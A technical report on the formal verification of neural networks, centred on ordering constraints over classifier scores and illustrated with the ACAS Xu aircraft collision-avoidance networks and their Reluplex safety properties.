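# Formal verification and repair of neural network output properties

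## Networks, output scores and the collision-avoidance example

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Computer scientists developed it for hardware and conventional programs and later applied it to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Sometimes the proof fails because the network violates the requirement. Repair then means changing the network or correcting its outputs so that it complies. Much of this work concerns networks that choose among a fixed set of options, such as the kinds of object in a photograph or the manoeuvres open to an aircraft. Such a network gives each option a score, and a safety requirement often concerns only which scores are higher than which others.

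### What a network computes

For the purposes of verification, a neural network is a function f that takes n numbers and returns m numbers. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define it as a stack of layers, each of which turns a list of numbers x into g(Ax + b). The matrix A holds the layer's weights and the vector b its biases, and training adjusts both until the outputs fit the examples. The function g is called the activation function. Most networks that verification researchers study use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and each neuron in them computes one number. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so its outputs can be negative.

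One of Bollig's examples is a small network that computes the larger of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its single hidden layer has three neurons, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The output is the first plus the second minus the third. Since ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = x₂, the output equals max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is max(x₁, x₂).

When x₁ > x₂ > 0, the first two ReLUs are active (they pass their inputs on), the third is inactive (it returns zero), and the output is x₁. Fixing each ReLU as active or inactive always reduces the network to a single linear function plus a constant. Inputs that share the same pattern of active and inactive ReLUs form a linear region, which is bounded by linear inequalities. The example has four such regions, depending on whether x₁ exceeds x₂ and whether x₂ is positive. Larger networks can have far more, because k ReLUs allow up to 2ᵏ patterns. For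 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although many of these patterns may not correspond to any input.

The network's m outputs form the output vector, whose entries are called scores or logits. A classifier picks the option with the highest score, an operation written argmax. Sorting the scores from highest to lowest ranks all the options. For example, if the output vector is (2.1, 0.4, 3.0, −1.2, 2.8), the network picks option 3, and the full ranking is 3, 5, 1, 2, 4.

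### ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu networks recur throughout the literature on verification and repair. ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems that warn of a possible mid-air collision and advise a manoeuvre. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), a committee of the aviation standards body RTCA developed ACAS Xu. Every second, the system gives the aircraft that carries it (the ownship) one of five advisories about a nearby aircraft (the intruder): clear of conflict (no action needed), a weak left or weak right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or strong right turn at 3 degrees per second.

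The advisories come from a table that holds a score for every action in every situation. Its designers computed the scores by modelling an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table has 120 million grid points over seven variables, with five scores at each, or 600 million numbers. It takes over 2 GB, even after the designers thinned the original table by a factor of 180. That is too large for the certified hardware on existing aircraft, for which under 120 MB would have been acceptable.

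*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) proposed training a neural network to reproduce the table, so that an aircraft would need to store only the network's weights. The network had about 600,000 parameters and reduced storage a thousandfold, but computing an advisory took fifty times as long as looking it up. The remedy was to use 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). The other five variables are the inputs to each network.

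| Variable | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| ψ | intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| v_own | ownship's speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| a_prev | previous advisory | selects the network (5 values) |
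| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | selects the network (9 values, 0 to 100 s) |

Each of the 45 networks that verification researchers use has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, for a total of 300 ReLUs. Together, the 45 networks take up less than 3 MB. The 2018 paper describes a version with 45 neurons per layer.

Over 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision, the usual measure of performance, at 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with their final networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table, though the networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often. The networks are still a research design, as the title of Bak and Tran's *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) indicates. Averages also don't show where the errors occur. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with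 Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that networks imitate the table best in the large, uniform areas where the right advisory is "clear of conflict", and worst where the aircraft should turn. One current line of work therefore keeps a network but stores the exact table entries for regions where a check cannot confirm the network's behaviour. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) extends this approach.

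Papers on these networks differ in the sign they give the scores. In the original table the best advisory has the highest score, but the networks return costs, so their lowest output is best. Many later papers, including *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* by Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), flip the sign back so that the highest score is best. The rest of this report does the same, so its inequalities may look reversed beside those in the original publications. The two forms are equivalent, since negating the weights and biases of the last layer converts one into the other.

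### Properties, counterexamples and the limits of testing

Most later papers use the requirements from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). Reluplex is a verifier, a program that takes a network and a property and either proves the property or finds an input that breaks it. To evaluate it, its developers wrote ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

Property 3 concerns an intruder directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. It applies to every input that satisfies

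1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

The intruder is thus less than 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, and on a nearly opposite heading. At those speeds, the horizontal gap closes in under a second. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score for any such input, but it does not specify which of the four turns should.

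A property of this kind consists of a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output. The property holds if, for every input x that satisfies P, the output f(x) satisfies Q. A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q.

| Property | Situation | Required of the scores | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intruder distant and much slower | clear of conflict scores no worse than a fixed threshold | 45 |
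| 2 | same as property 1 | clear of conflict is not last | 36 |
| 3 | intruder directly ahead, moving towards the ownship | clear of conflict is not first | 42 |
| 4 | intruder directly ahead, moving away but more slowly than the ownship | clear of conflict is not first | 42 |
| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | strong right is first | 1 |
| 6 | intruder sufficiently far away | clear of conflict is first | 1 |
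| 7 | large vertical separation | neither strong turn is first | 1 |
| 8 | large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | clear of conflict or weak left is first | 1 |
| 9 | intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | strong left is first | 1 |
| 10 | intruder far away | clear of conflict is first | 1 |

The last column gives the number of networks to which Katz and colleagues applied each property. They label each network N with two indices. The first indicates the previous advisory (in the order clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right), and the second indicates τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 seconds). For example, Property 8 applies to N₂,₉, the network for a previous advisory of weak left and τ = 100 seconds. Properties 2 to 10 are ordering constraints because they only compare scores with one another.

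Earlier certification work on collision avoidance relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient for networks. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) give the same reason in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, which is that a simulation covers finitely many encounters, while a network is a complicated function on a continuum of them. The precondition of property 3 alone admits infinitely many inputs, so passing any number of tests cannot prove the property, although a single failure refutes it. Even a network that matched the table at all 120 million grid points could produce any output between them.

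It takes very little to hide a fault from a test. Consider a single input x and the expression

h · [ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − ε) + ReLU(x − a − 2ε)] / ε.

Adding three ReLUs to a network can raise the score of a wrong option by any amount h inside an interval of width 2ε, without changing any other output. The added function is zero up to a, climbs to h at a + ε, returns to zero at a + 2ε and stays there. If the interval lies between two neighbouring test points, the tests cannot reveal the change. Passing the tests therefore does not rule out such a function, although training may not produce one this contrived.

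Rounding each input to one of finitely many values before running the network makes exhaustive testing possible. Bak and Tran describe systems that do this, and trying every value then amounts to a proof. But rounding changes the system, and the number of combinations to try grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Verifiers of the original network instead divide its infinitely many possible inputs into finitely many linear regions. The network is a linear function on each region, which makes its properties comparatively easy to prove there.

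### Why the order below first place matters

If ACAS Xu always issued the top-ranked advisory of a single network run, only first place would count. It does not work like that, because the sensors are imperfect and the system never knows the exact state of the encounter. It works with a handful of possible states s₁, s₂, … and a weight b(sᵢ) for each. Writing Q(s, a) for the score of advisory a in state s, the system chooses the advisory with the largest weighted total

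Σᵢ b(sᵢ) · Q(sᵢ, a).

An advisory can score highest on this total without ranking first in any of the states. Suppose two states are equally likely. Clear of conflict scores 9 and both weak turns score 3 in each state. Strong left scores 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, while strong right scores 0 in the first and 10 in the second. The averages are 9 for clear of conflict, 5 for each strong turn and 3 for each weak turn. The system therefore advises no action, although a strong turn ranks first in each state.

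These invented numbers show a limit of property 3. The network satisfies the property's postcondition at both states, but the system still advises clear of conflict. A stricter requirement would survive the averaging. If clear of conflict scores below strong left in every state under consideration, its weighted total is also lower, because adding inequalities that point the same way preserves them. So a constraint on a particular pair of advisories can carry over from the network to the system's decision, while a constraint on which advisory ranks first does not.

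Leino and colleagues cite the averaging as their reason for stating safety properties over the whole ranking. The totals also depend on how far apart the scores are, so Julian and colleagues, who designed the networks, trained them for both accurate scores and correct order. An ordinary squared-error objective gave accurate scores but often swapped the top two advisories, whose scores are close in many states. Where the table called for a turn, the network chose the same turn in only 72–74% of states. Julian and colleagues then penalised errors more heavily when they pushed the best advisory down or the others up, and agreement rose to 90–94%.

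The scores of lower-ranked advisories also matter elsewhere in the system. When several intruders are present, ACAS Xu can add up each advisory's scores across all of them before it chooses. It also adjusts the scores during flight. After a strong turn, for instance, it lowers the scores for "clear of conflict" and the weak turns so that the alert does not end too early. In 2018, Julian and colleagues found that this adjustment changed the table's decisions much more than the network's, because the training penalty had widened the gap between the two best scores and the same deduction no longer changed which advisory ranked first. They retrained the networks with the adjusted decisions as the target, which brought the networks and the table back into closer agreement.

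## Ordering constraints and what they can express

Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties compare scores only with one another. Leino and colleagues formally defined this kind of requirement and called it a safe-ordering constraint. The definition covers many published specifications for classifiers, including some unrelated to aircraft.

### The definition

The precondition P of an ordering constraint is a decidable statement about the input x, which means that a program can always work out whether a given x satisfies it. The postcondition Q concerns the output vector y = f(x), whose entries Leino and colleagues number from 0 to m − 1. Its basic unit is a comparison of two scores, and "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) combine these units into longer formulas:

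Q ::= yᵢ < yⱼ | Q ∧ Q | Q ∨ Q.

The vertical bars separate the permitted forms. A single comparison is a postcondition, and joining two postconditions with either connective gives another. A specification usually contains several constraints. For any input, the output must satisfy the postcondition of every constraint whose precondition holds for that input.

The grammar has no symbol for "not" or "equals". Leino and colleagues assume that all the entries of y are different, so exactly one of yᵢ < yⱼ and yⱼ < yᵢ is true. Reversing a comparison therefore negates it. Negating a longer formula requires reversing every comparison and swapping ∧ with ∨. For three classes, "class 0 is first" is y₁ < y₀ ∧ y₂ < y₀, and its negation is y₀ < y₁ ∨ y₀ < y₂.

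ReLU networks produce ties because their scores change continuously with the input. If two inputs give different rankings, some pair of scores yᵢ and yⱼ must be equal at a point between them, where both yᵢ < yⱼ and yⱼ < yᵢ are false. This makes the "not first" constraint cautious. If "clear of conflict" ties with a turn for first place, the output violates the constraint, whichever of the two the system would have picked.

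When no scores are tied, each output vector has exactly one ranking, and the grammar can express any requirement that depends only on that ranking. A chain of m − 1 comparisons describes a single ranking, and ∨ can join the chains for all the allowed rankings. Five advisories have 5! = 120 rankings, and each set of allowed rankings is a different postcondition, so there are 2¹²⁰ (about 10³⁶) postconditions. The grammar cannot constrain the size of a score, as property 1 requires, or compare the network's outputs on two inputs.

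### Four examples

For ACAS Xu, let class 0 be clear of conflict, 1 weak left, 2 weak right, 3 strong left and 4 strong right. Property 3, whose precondition is the list of ranges given earlier, requires that clear of conflict not rank first. Its postcondition is

y₀ < y₁ ∨ y₀ < y₂ ∨ y₀ < y₃ ∨ y₀ < y₄.

One turn with a higher score than clear of conflict is enough.

Property 2 requires that clear of conflict not rank last when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues set its precondition at ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1145 and v_int ≤ 60. The postcondition has the same comparisons, reversed:

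y₁ < y₀ ∨ y₂ < y₀ ∨ y₃ < y₀ ∨ y₄ < y₀.

The third example is local robustness. Slight changes to an input can make a classifier change its decision, and an attacker can search for such changes deliberately. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at a point p if it assigns the same class to p and to every input within distance δ of p. They measure distance by the largest change in any single coordinate, so the "ball" around p is really a box. If the network assigns class c to p, the constraint is

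P: |xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ δ for every input coordinate i

Q: yⱼ < y_c for every class j other than c, all joined by ∧.

Each point needs its own constraint. The constraint requires only that class c have the highest output, and it does not fix the order of the other classes. Since c need not be the correct class, a network can be robust at a point and still misclassify it.

The last example comes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which fall into 20 superclasses of five. The superclass "trees", for instance, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. Leino and colleagues require the five highest-ranked classes to share the superclass of the predicted class, so a network that predicts oak must also rank the other four trees above everything that is not a tree. This takes one constraint for each superclass S:

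P: the highest-scoring class in f(x) belongs to S

Q: yⱼ < yᵢ for every class i in S and every class j outside S, all joined by ∧.

Each postcondition contains 5 × 95 = 475 comparisons.

Unlike the other three preconditions, this one depends on the network's prediction. It is decidable, but a program has to run the network to check it, and the set of inputs it covers changes with the weights. Moving the prediction into the postcondition removes this dependence. The 20 constraints are equivalent to a single constraint that applies to every input and joins the 20 postconditions with ∨. If the top five classes are exactly the members of some superclass, the predicted class is one of them.

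### Testing whether a constraint can be met

If a specification contradicts itself at some input, no network can satisfy it there, so no repair can succeed. For comparisons joined only by ∧ (a conjunction), the order graph that Leino and colleagues use in their proofs gives a quick test for contradictions. The graph has a point for each class and, for each comparison, an arrow from the class with the larger score to the class with the smaller one, so yⱼ < yᵢ becomes i → j. Some output vector satisfies the conjunction exactly when the arrows form no cycle.

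A cycle rules out a solution because the scores must fall at each arrow, so the class at the start would have to score lower than itself. If there is no cycle, topological sorting constructs a solution. It picks a class with no incoming arrow, gives it the highest score, removes it along with its outgoing arrows, and repeats with the next lower score. Such a class always exists, since otherwise following arrows backwards would eventually revisit a class, which would mean there is a cycle. The running time grows linearly with the number of classes and comparisons.

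Consider this conjunction for the five advisories:

y₀ < y₃ ∧ y₀ < y₁ ∧ y₁ < y₃ ∧ y₂ < y₁.

The arrows are 3 → 0, 1 → 0, 3 → 1 and 1 → 2. Classes 3 and 4 have no incoming arrows, so either can be ranked first. If class 3 is first, class 1 can come next, and classes 0, 2 and 4 can then follow in any order. The ranking 3, 1, 0, 2, 4 with scores from 5 down to 1 gives the output vector (3, 4, 2, 5, 1), which satisfies all four comparisons.

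Adding y₃ < y₂ means that strong left must score below weak right. The new arrow 2 → 3 completes the cycle 3 → 1 → 2 → 3, and the conjunction would require y₃ > y₁ > y₂ > y₃. No two of the five comparisons contradict each other directly, so the contradiction appears only when one follows the whole cycle.

Constraints that can each be satisfied alone can also contradict each other. Suppose a designer requires local robustness in boxes around two points, which the network currently classifies as a and b, and the boxes overlap. At every input in the overlap, a must score higher than b and b must score higher than a, which is a cycle of length two. No network can satisfy both constraints, so the designer has to shrink one of the boxes or change one of the classes.

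Any postcondition that contains "or" can be rewritten in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of conjunctions joined by ∨. The postcondition is satisfiable if at least one conjunction has no cycle. For example, "clear of conflict is neither first nor last" expands into 4 × 4 = 16 conjunctions, each of which places one advisory above clear of conflict and one below it. Four of them are cyclic because they place the same advisory both above and below. The other 12 are satisfiable, so the postcondition is too.

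### Why "or" can make the test hard

This expansion can be exponentially long. A formula that joins k two-way choices with ∧ expands into 2ᵏ conjunctions, so 50 such choices produce about 10¹⁵ order graphs. No known method avoids exponential growth in every case, because deciding whether an arbitrary and/or combination of comparisons is satisfiable is NP-complete.

A problem is in the class NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the proposed solution is a ranking, and checking it only requires looking up each comparison. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm.

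The proof of hardness relies on an older puzzle called betweenness. It asks whether there is a ranking of a set of items that satisfies a list of demands of the form "b lies between a and c". Each demand translates directly into the grammar of ordering constraints:

(y_a < y_b ∧ y_b < y_c) ∨ (y_c < y_b ∧ y_b < y_a).

A fast test for arbitrary ordering constraints would therefore solve betweenness quickly too, and betweenness is NP-complete.

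Some constraints that use "or" are easy to solve. *Variations on an Ordering Theme with Constraints*, by Guttmann and Maucher, classifies all constraints on the order of three items. Three items have six possible orders, and a constraint allows some subset of them, so there are 2⁶ = 64 types. Many types are the same up to renaming the items or reversing the order, which leaves 13. Deciding whether a collection of constraints of the same type can all be satisfied at once takes polynomial time for six of these types and is NP-complete for the other seven.

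A small change to a constraint can change which group it falls into. The constraints "c < a or c < b" and "b < a or c < b" each have two comparisons and one "or", but collections of the first type are solvable in linear time, while collections of the second are NP-complete. For scores, the first type means that c is not the highest of the three, which is the pattern of property 3. Guttmann and Maucher encountered this type in a database problem, where the program had to store certain objects before others, and solved it with an extension of topological sorting.

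Their algorithm fills the ranking from the top. At each step it looks for a class that no remaining constraint requires to be below something else, places it next, and deletes every constraint this satisfies. Suppose class 0 must be below 1 or 2, class 1 below 2 or 3, and class 2 below 3. Only class 3 can go first. Placing it satisfies the second and third constraints, so classes 1 and 2 become available. Placing class 1 next satisfies the first constraint, and the remaining classes can follow in any order. If no class is available at some step, no ranking exists, because each remaining class must be below another remaining class. The same reasoning works when a constraint lists three or more alternatives.

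The constraint "not the lowest of the three" is equally easy, by symmetry. But a specification that uses both types can require c to be neither the highest nor the lowest of a, b and c, which places c between a and b. Combining the two easy types therefore gives the betweenness problem.

Manuel Bodirsky and Jan Kára later proved a general version of this division. They showed that, for any finite list of constraint types defined by comparing numbers, the problem of satisfying a collection of such constraints is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. According to *Essential Convexity and Complexity of Semi-Algebraic Constraints* (2012), the polynomial-time problems fall into nine classes. *Dichotomy for orderings?* (2025) builds on Bodirsky and Kára's result.

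A designer whose specification is contradictory may want to drop as few comparisons as possible. For a conjunction, this means deleting the fewest arrows needed to remove every cycle from the order graph. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard. *A Complexity Dichotomy for Temporal Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Bodirsky, Bonnet and Semanišinová, 2024) extends the division to such optimisation problems, where breaking a constraint incurs a penalty instead of being forbidden.

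These results matter less for the four examples than a reader might expect from the term "NP-complete". With five advisories, a program can try all 120 rankings. CIFAR-100 has far too many rankings to try, but its rule reduces to a single conjunction once the network has made its prediction. Hard cases have many classes and many interlocking alternatives. They are hard even without a network, since the question is only whether some output vector satisfies the constraint.

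### Safe outputs and correct outputs

Accuracy measures how often the correct class ranks first. An ordering constraint can fail even when the correct class is first. Suppose property 2 applies, the correct advisory is weak left (class 1), and the network returns

[100, 900, 300, 140, 500].

The network picks the correct advisory, so an accuracy test would count this output as a success. But the output violates property 2 because clear of conflict has the lowest score. Swapping the 100 and the 140 would satisfy the property and still rank weak left first.

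By contrast, the vector [500, 300, 900, 140, 100] satisfies property 2 but leads to the wrong turn. Leino and colleagues use "safe" to mean only that the output satisfies the stated constraints, so a safe network can still give poor advice.

Whether a network can be both safe and accurate depends on the specification. Leino and colleagues call accuracy consistent with safety if, for every input, some output vector satisfies all the constraints and ranks the correct class first. If a conjunction's order graph has no cycles, a class can rank first exactly when it has no incoming arrow. In the satisfiable example above, only strong left and strong right qualify, so if the correct advisory were weak left, any network that obeyed the constraint would get it wrong. For a postcondition with "or", at least one of its conjunctions must pass this test.

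The CIFAR-100 rule always passes the consistency test because, whatever the correct class is, an output vector can rank it first and the other classes in its superclass next. Local robustness fails the test if the box around a point contains inputs whose correct class is not c. Property 3 conflicts with the original table at any state in its region where the table ranks clear of conflict first, so a network that satisfies the property must disagree with the table there. The method that corrects outputs at run time is guaranteed never to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, but this guarantee depends on consistency.

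### Convexity and averaging

When ACAS Xu combines states, the result can violate "not first" even if the output for each state satisfies it, as the earlier example with two equally likely states showed. A set of vectors is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The vectors that satisfy yᵢ < yⱼ form a convex set because averaging preserves the inequality. A conjunction of such inequalities describes the overlap of their sets, which is also convex. A disjunction, such as "not first", describes their union, which may not be convex, so an average of vectors in the union can fall outside it.

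Three classes are enough to show the difference, here with invented numbers. The vectors (5, 6, 0) and (5, 0, 6) both keep class 0 out of first place, since class 1 scores higher in one and class 2 in the other, but their average, (5, 3, 3), puts class 0 first. The constraint "not last" fails in the same way. Class 0 is in the middle in both (1, 0, 9) and (1, 9, 0), but it is last in their average, (1, 4.5, 4.5).

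Ignoring ties, an ordering postcondition is preserved under every possible averaging of output vectors only if it is equivalent to a conjunction of comparisons. The set of vectors it allows is made up of whole regions, one for each allowed ranking, and these regions meet only where two scores are equal. Each flat boundary of the set therefore lies where some yᵢ = yⱼ. If the set is convex, as preservation under averaging requires, it consists of all the vectors on the correct side of every boundary, and each boundary gives one comparison in the conjunction.

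| Requirement for ACAS Xu | Postcondition | Rankings allowed, of 120 | Survives averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear of conflict is first (properties 6, 10) | y₁ < y₀ ∧ y₂ < y₀ ∧ y₃ < y₀ ∧ y₄ < y₀ | 24 | yes |
| clear of conflict is not first (3, 4) | y₀ < y₁ ∨ y₀ < y₂ ∨ y₀ < y₃ ∨ y₀ < y₄ | 96 | no |
| clear of conflict is not last (2) | y₁ < y₀ ∨ y₂ < y₀ ∨ y₃ < y₀ ∨ y₄ < y₀ | 96 | no |
| clear of conflict or weak left is first (8) | (y₂ < y₀ ∧ y₃ < y₀ ∧ y₄ < y₀) ∨ (y₂ < y₁ ∧ y₃ < y₁ ∧ y₄ < y₁) | 48 | no |
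| clear of conflict is below strong left | y₀ < y₃ | 60 | yes |

The last row is a constraint that a designer might substitute for property 3 so that the guarantee also holds for the averaged decision; it is not one of the ten properties. However, it forbids 60 rankings instead of 24, including some that put strong right first and strong left last, which may be the right response to some encounters. A less drastic option is to divide the region of property 3 into parts and name one turn for each part. The guarantee then holds after averaging whenever all the states being considered lie in parts with the same named turn.

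Convexity also affects how easily an algorithm can find suitable scores. A network's inputs and weights limit the orders its scores can take, and many verification and repair methods describe this dependence with linear equations and inequalities. Adding these makes "not first" much harder to handle than it was for Guttmann and Maucher's algorithm. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, ε is a small positive number, and the three scores are 0, ε − x and x − 1 + ε, then the first score is not the highest exactly when x < ε or x > 1 − ε. This makes x behave almost like a yes/no variable, and a system with many such variables can encode any logical puzzle. More generally, *Essential Convexity and Complexity of Semi-Algebraic Constraints* proves that once the linear constraints are available, the problem is NP-hard unless every "or" joins at most one equation or inequality to conditions of the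 form "these two quantities differ".

A linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities and is solvable in polynomial time, can therefore express "clear of conflict is first" if each strict comparison is replaced with a small required gap between the two scores. For "clear of conflict is not first", someone has to choose which of the four turns should beat it, or solve a separate program for each turn. If the requirement applies to k inputs at once, there are 4ᵏ combinations of turns, or more than a million for ten inputs.

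## How ordering constraints differ from other specifications

An input-output specification requires a network to map every input in one set to an output in another set. Ordering constraints are one kind, and others limit the size of a score or of a combination of scores. Some requirements do not fit this form because they concern the network's outputs on two inputs or the rate at which its scores change.

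### The main kinds of specification

A value bound compares a score with a fixed number c:

yᵢ ≥ c.

Property 1 of ACAS Xu, the exception among the ten, has this form, with i = 0. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. Of its 186 ACAS Xu problems, 45 concern property 1 and the other 141 are ordering constraints. Value bounds suit networks that estimate a quantity instead of choosing an option. For example, one network in the contest estimates how long an aircraft component will last, and its estimate must stay within an expected range. Ordering constraints cannot apply to a network with a single output, because there is no second score to compare.

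A linear constraint bounds a weighted sum of scores:

a₀y₀ + a₁y₁ + … + aₘ₋₁yₘ₋₁ ≤ b.

A value bound is a linear constraint with one non-zero weight. A comparison of two scores is a linear constraint with weights 1 and −1 and b = 0, apart from the difference between < and ≤. Linear constraints can also express a margin. For example, "weak left beats clear of conflict by at least γ" is y₀ − y₁ ≤ −γ.

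Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, write all such requirements as h(f(x)) > 0, where h turns the output vector into one number. For local robustness, h is the smallest gap between the score of the required class and any other score. The same device works for every ordering constraint: replace yᵢ < yⱼ with yⱼ − yᵢ, "and" with the minimum, and "or" with the maximum. "Clear of conflict is not first" then becomes

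max(y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄) − y₀ > 0.

Whether the output satisfies the constraint depends only on the sign of the difference between the scores for the best turn and for "clear of conflict", not on the size of that difference.

A relational property compares the outputs on two inputs x and x′. Global robustness requires nearby inputs to receive the same class throughout a region R:

for all x, x′ in R: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ, then argmax f(x) = argmax f(x′).

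If R is connected, this property is far too strict. A chain of inputs in R, each within δ of the next, links any two points. The class cannot change from one input in the chain to the next, so the network must assign one class to all of R. A usable version has to exempt inputs near the boundary between classes, perhaps by applying only where the top score leads by a stated margin. Another option, as Bollig suggests, is to restrict x to a chosen set, such as the training images, and let x′ be any nearby input. If the set is finite, the property reduces to a list of local robustness constraints, one for each input in the set.

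Individual fairness has the same structure, with a different condition on the inputs:

if xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every non-sensitive feature i, then argmax f(x) = argmax f(x′).

In Bollig's example, a network that decides on loans must give the same decision to two applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity. Monotonicity is also relational, since it requires a larger input to produce an output at least as large.

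Placing two copies of a network side by side turns a relational property into an input-output specification. The combined network takes x and x′ and returns 2m scores, y and y′. Both copies choose the same class if some class ranks first in both y and y′. Ignoring ties, this condition is an ordering constraint on the combined network but not on the original. For five classes, it has five alternatives, one per class, each with eight comparisons. The construction helps a verifier, which can analyze both inputs together, but not a program that corrects one output at a time.

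Gradient constraints limit how fast a score changes with an input:

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ ≥ 0.

A monotonicity constraint requires that score i never fall as input j rises. In a ReLU network, each derivative is constant within a linear region and may jump at the region's edges, where it may not exist. For the network that computes max(x₁, x₂), the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 where x₁ > x₂ and 0 where x₁ < x₂, so the network is monotonic in x₁. No ordering constraint can replace a monotonicity constraint, because subtracting 10x₁ from every score leaves all rankings unchanged but lowers every derivative with respect to x₁ by 10, which can make a score fall as x₁ rises.

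### What survives rescaling

Applying a strictly increasing function g to every score doesn't change which ordering constraints a network satisfies, because yᵢ < yⱼ exactly when g(yᵢ) < g(yⱼ). The counterexamples to the constraints it violates also stay the same.

Changing the temperature is a common way to rescale a classifier's scores. Many classifiers convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class i the probability e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T), where the temperature T is a positive number. For the scores (2.1, 0.4, 3.0, −1.2, 2.8), the third class has a probability of 43% at T = 1, 23% at T = 10 and 88% at T = 0.1, but the ranking stays the same. An ordering constraint therefore holds for the probabilities exactly when it holds for the scores. A value bound such as y₃ ≥ 2 holds for the original scores but fails after division by T = 10 reduces the third score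 from 3.0 to 0.3.

Ignoring ties, ordering constraints are the only postconditions whose truth never changes when the same strictly increasing function is applied to every score. If two output vectors have the same ranking, some strictly increasing function maps one to the other. Plotting each score in the first vector against the matching score in the second and joining the points with straight lines gives such a function. A postcondition unaffected by all these functions must therefore accept both vectors or reject both. This means it depends only on the ranking, so the grammar of ordering constraints can express it. Invariance to temperature is a weaker condition. For example, dividing every score by the temperature T does not change whether the gap comparison y₁ − y₀ > y₂ − y₁ holds, but applying some other strictly increasing functions does.

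Violations of ordering constraints are also easier to correct, because these constraints depend only on how the scores are ranked. If some ranking satisfies the constraint, a program can sort the existing scores and assign them to the classes in that order, without changing any values. Swapping scores can fix a violation of the bound y₀ ≥ c only if one of the scores is already at least c.

| Kind | Example | After the same increasing function is applied to all scores | Can permuting one output's scores fix it? |
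|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering constraint | y₀ < y₁ ∨ y₀ < y₂ | unchanged | yes, if some ranking satisfies it |
| Value bound | y₀ ≥ c | may change | only if some score reaches c |
| Linear constraint | y₁ − y₀ ≥ γ | may change | only if two scores are far enough apart |
| Relational property | argmax f(x) = argmax f(x′) | unchanged | only if the other output is known |
| Gradient constraint | ∂y₀/∂x₁ ≥ 0 | sign kept if the function's slope is positive, size may change | no, it concerns nearby inputs too |

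An ordering constraint cannot specify how much higher one score must be than another. If it requires class 1 to score higher than class 0, it accepts the scores (0, 0.001) and (0, 1000) equally, although a tiny disturbance could reverse the order of the first pair.

An ordering constraint cannot require a minimum probability. At softmax temperature T = 1, "class c has a probability of at least 90%" is equivalent to Σⱼ e^(yⱼ − y_c) ≤ 1/9, where the sum is over the other classes. With two classes, this requires a margin of at least ln 9, or about 2.2. With five, a margin of ln 9 over each other class is necessary but may not be enough, while a margin of ln 36, or about 3.6, is always enough.

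A bound on individual output values cannot express calibrated confidence either. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, which depends on frequencies over many inputs.

### When raw scores matter

Leino and colleagues exclude value bounds, arguing that a network only approximates its target and its scores are usually uncalibrated, so exact values mean less than their order. They add that a designer can freely rescale the scores without changing how the network classifies. This is a good argument when the rest of the system uses only the ranking, but ACAS Xu compares weighted totals of raw scores.

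Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the decision there either, because it scales all the totals by the same factor. Other increasing functions can change the decision. In the earlier example with two equally likely states, clear of conflict wins with an average of 9, against 5 for each strong turn. Raising every score to the seventh power preserves the ranking in each state, but clear of conflict then averages 9⁷ = 4,782,969 and each strong turn averages 10⁷/2 = 5,000,000, so the system advises a strong turn.

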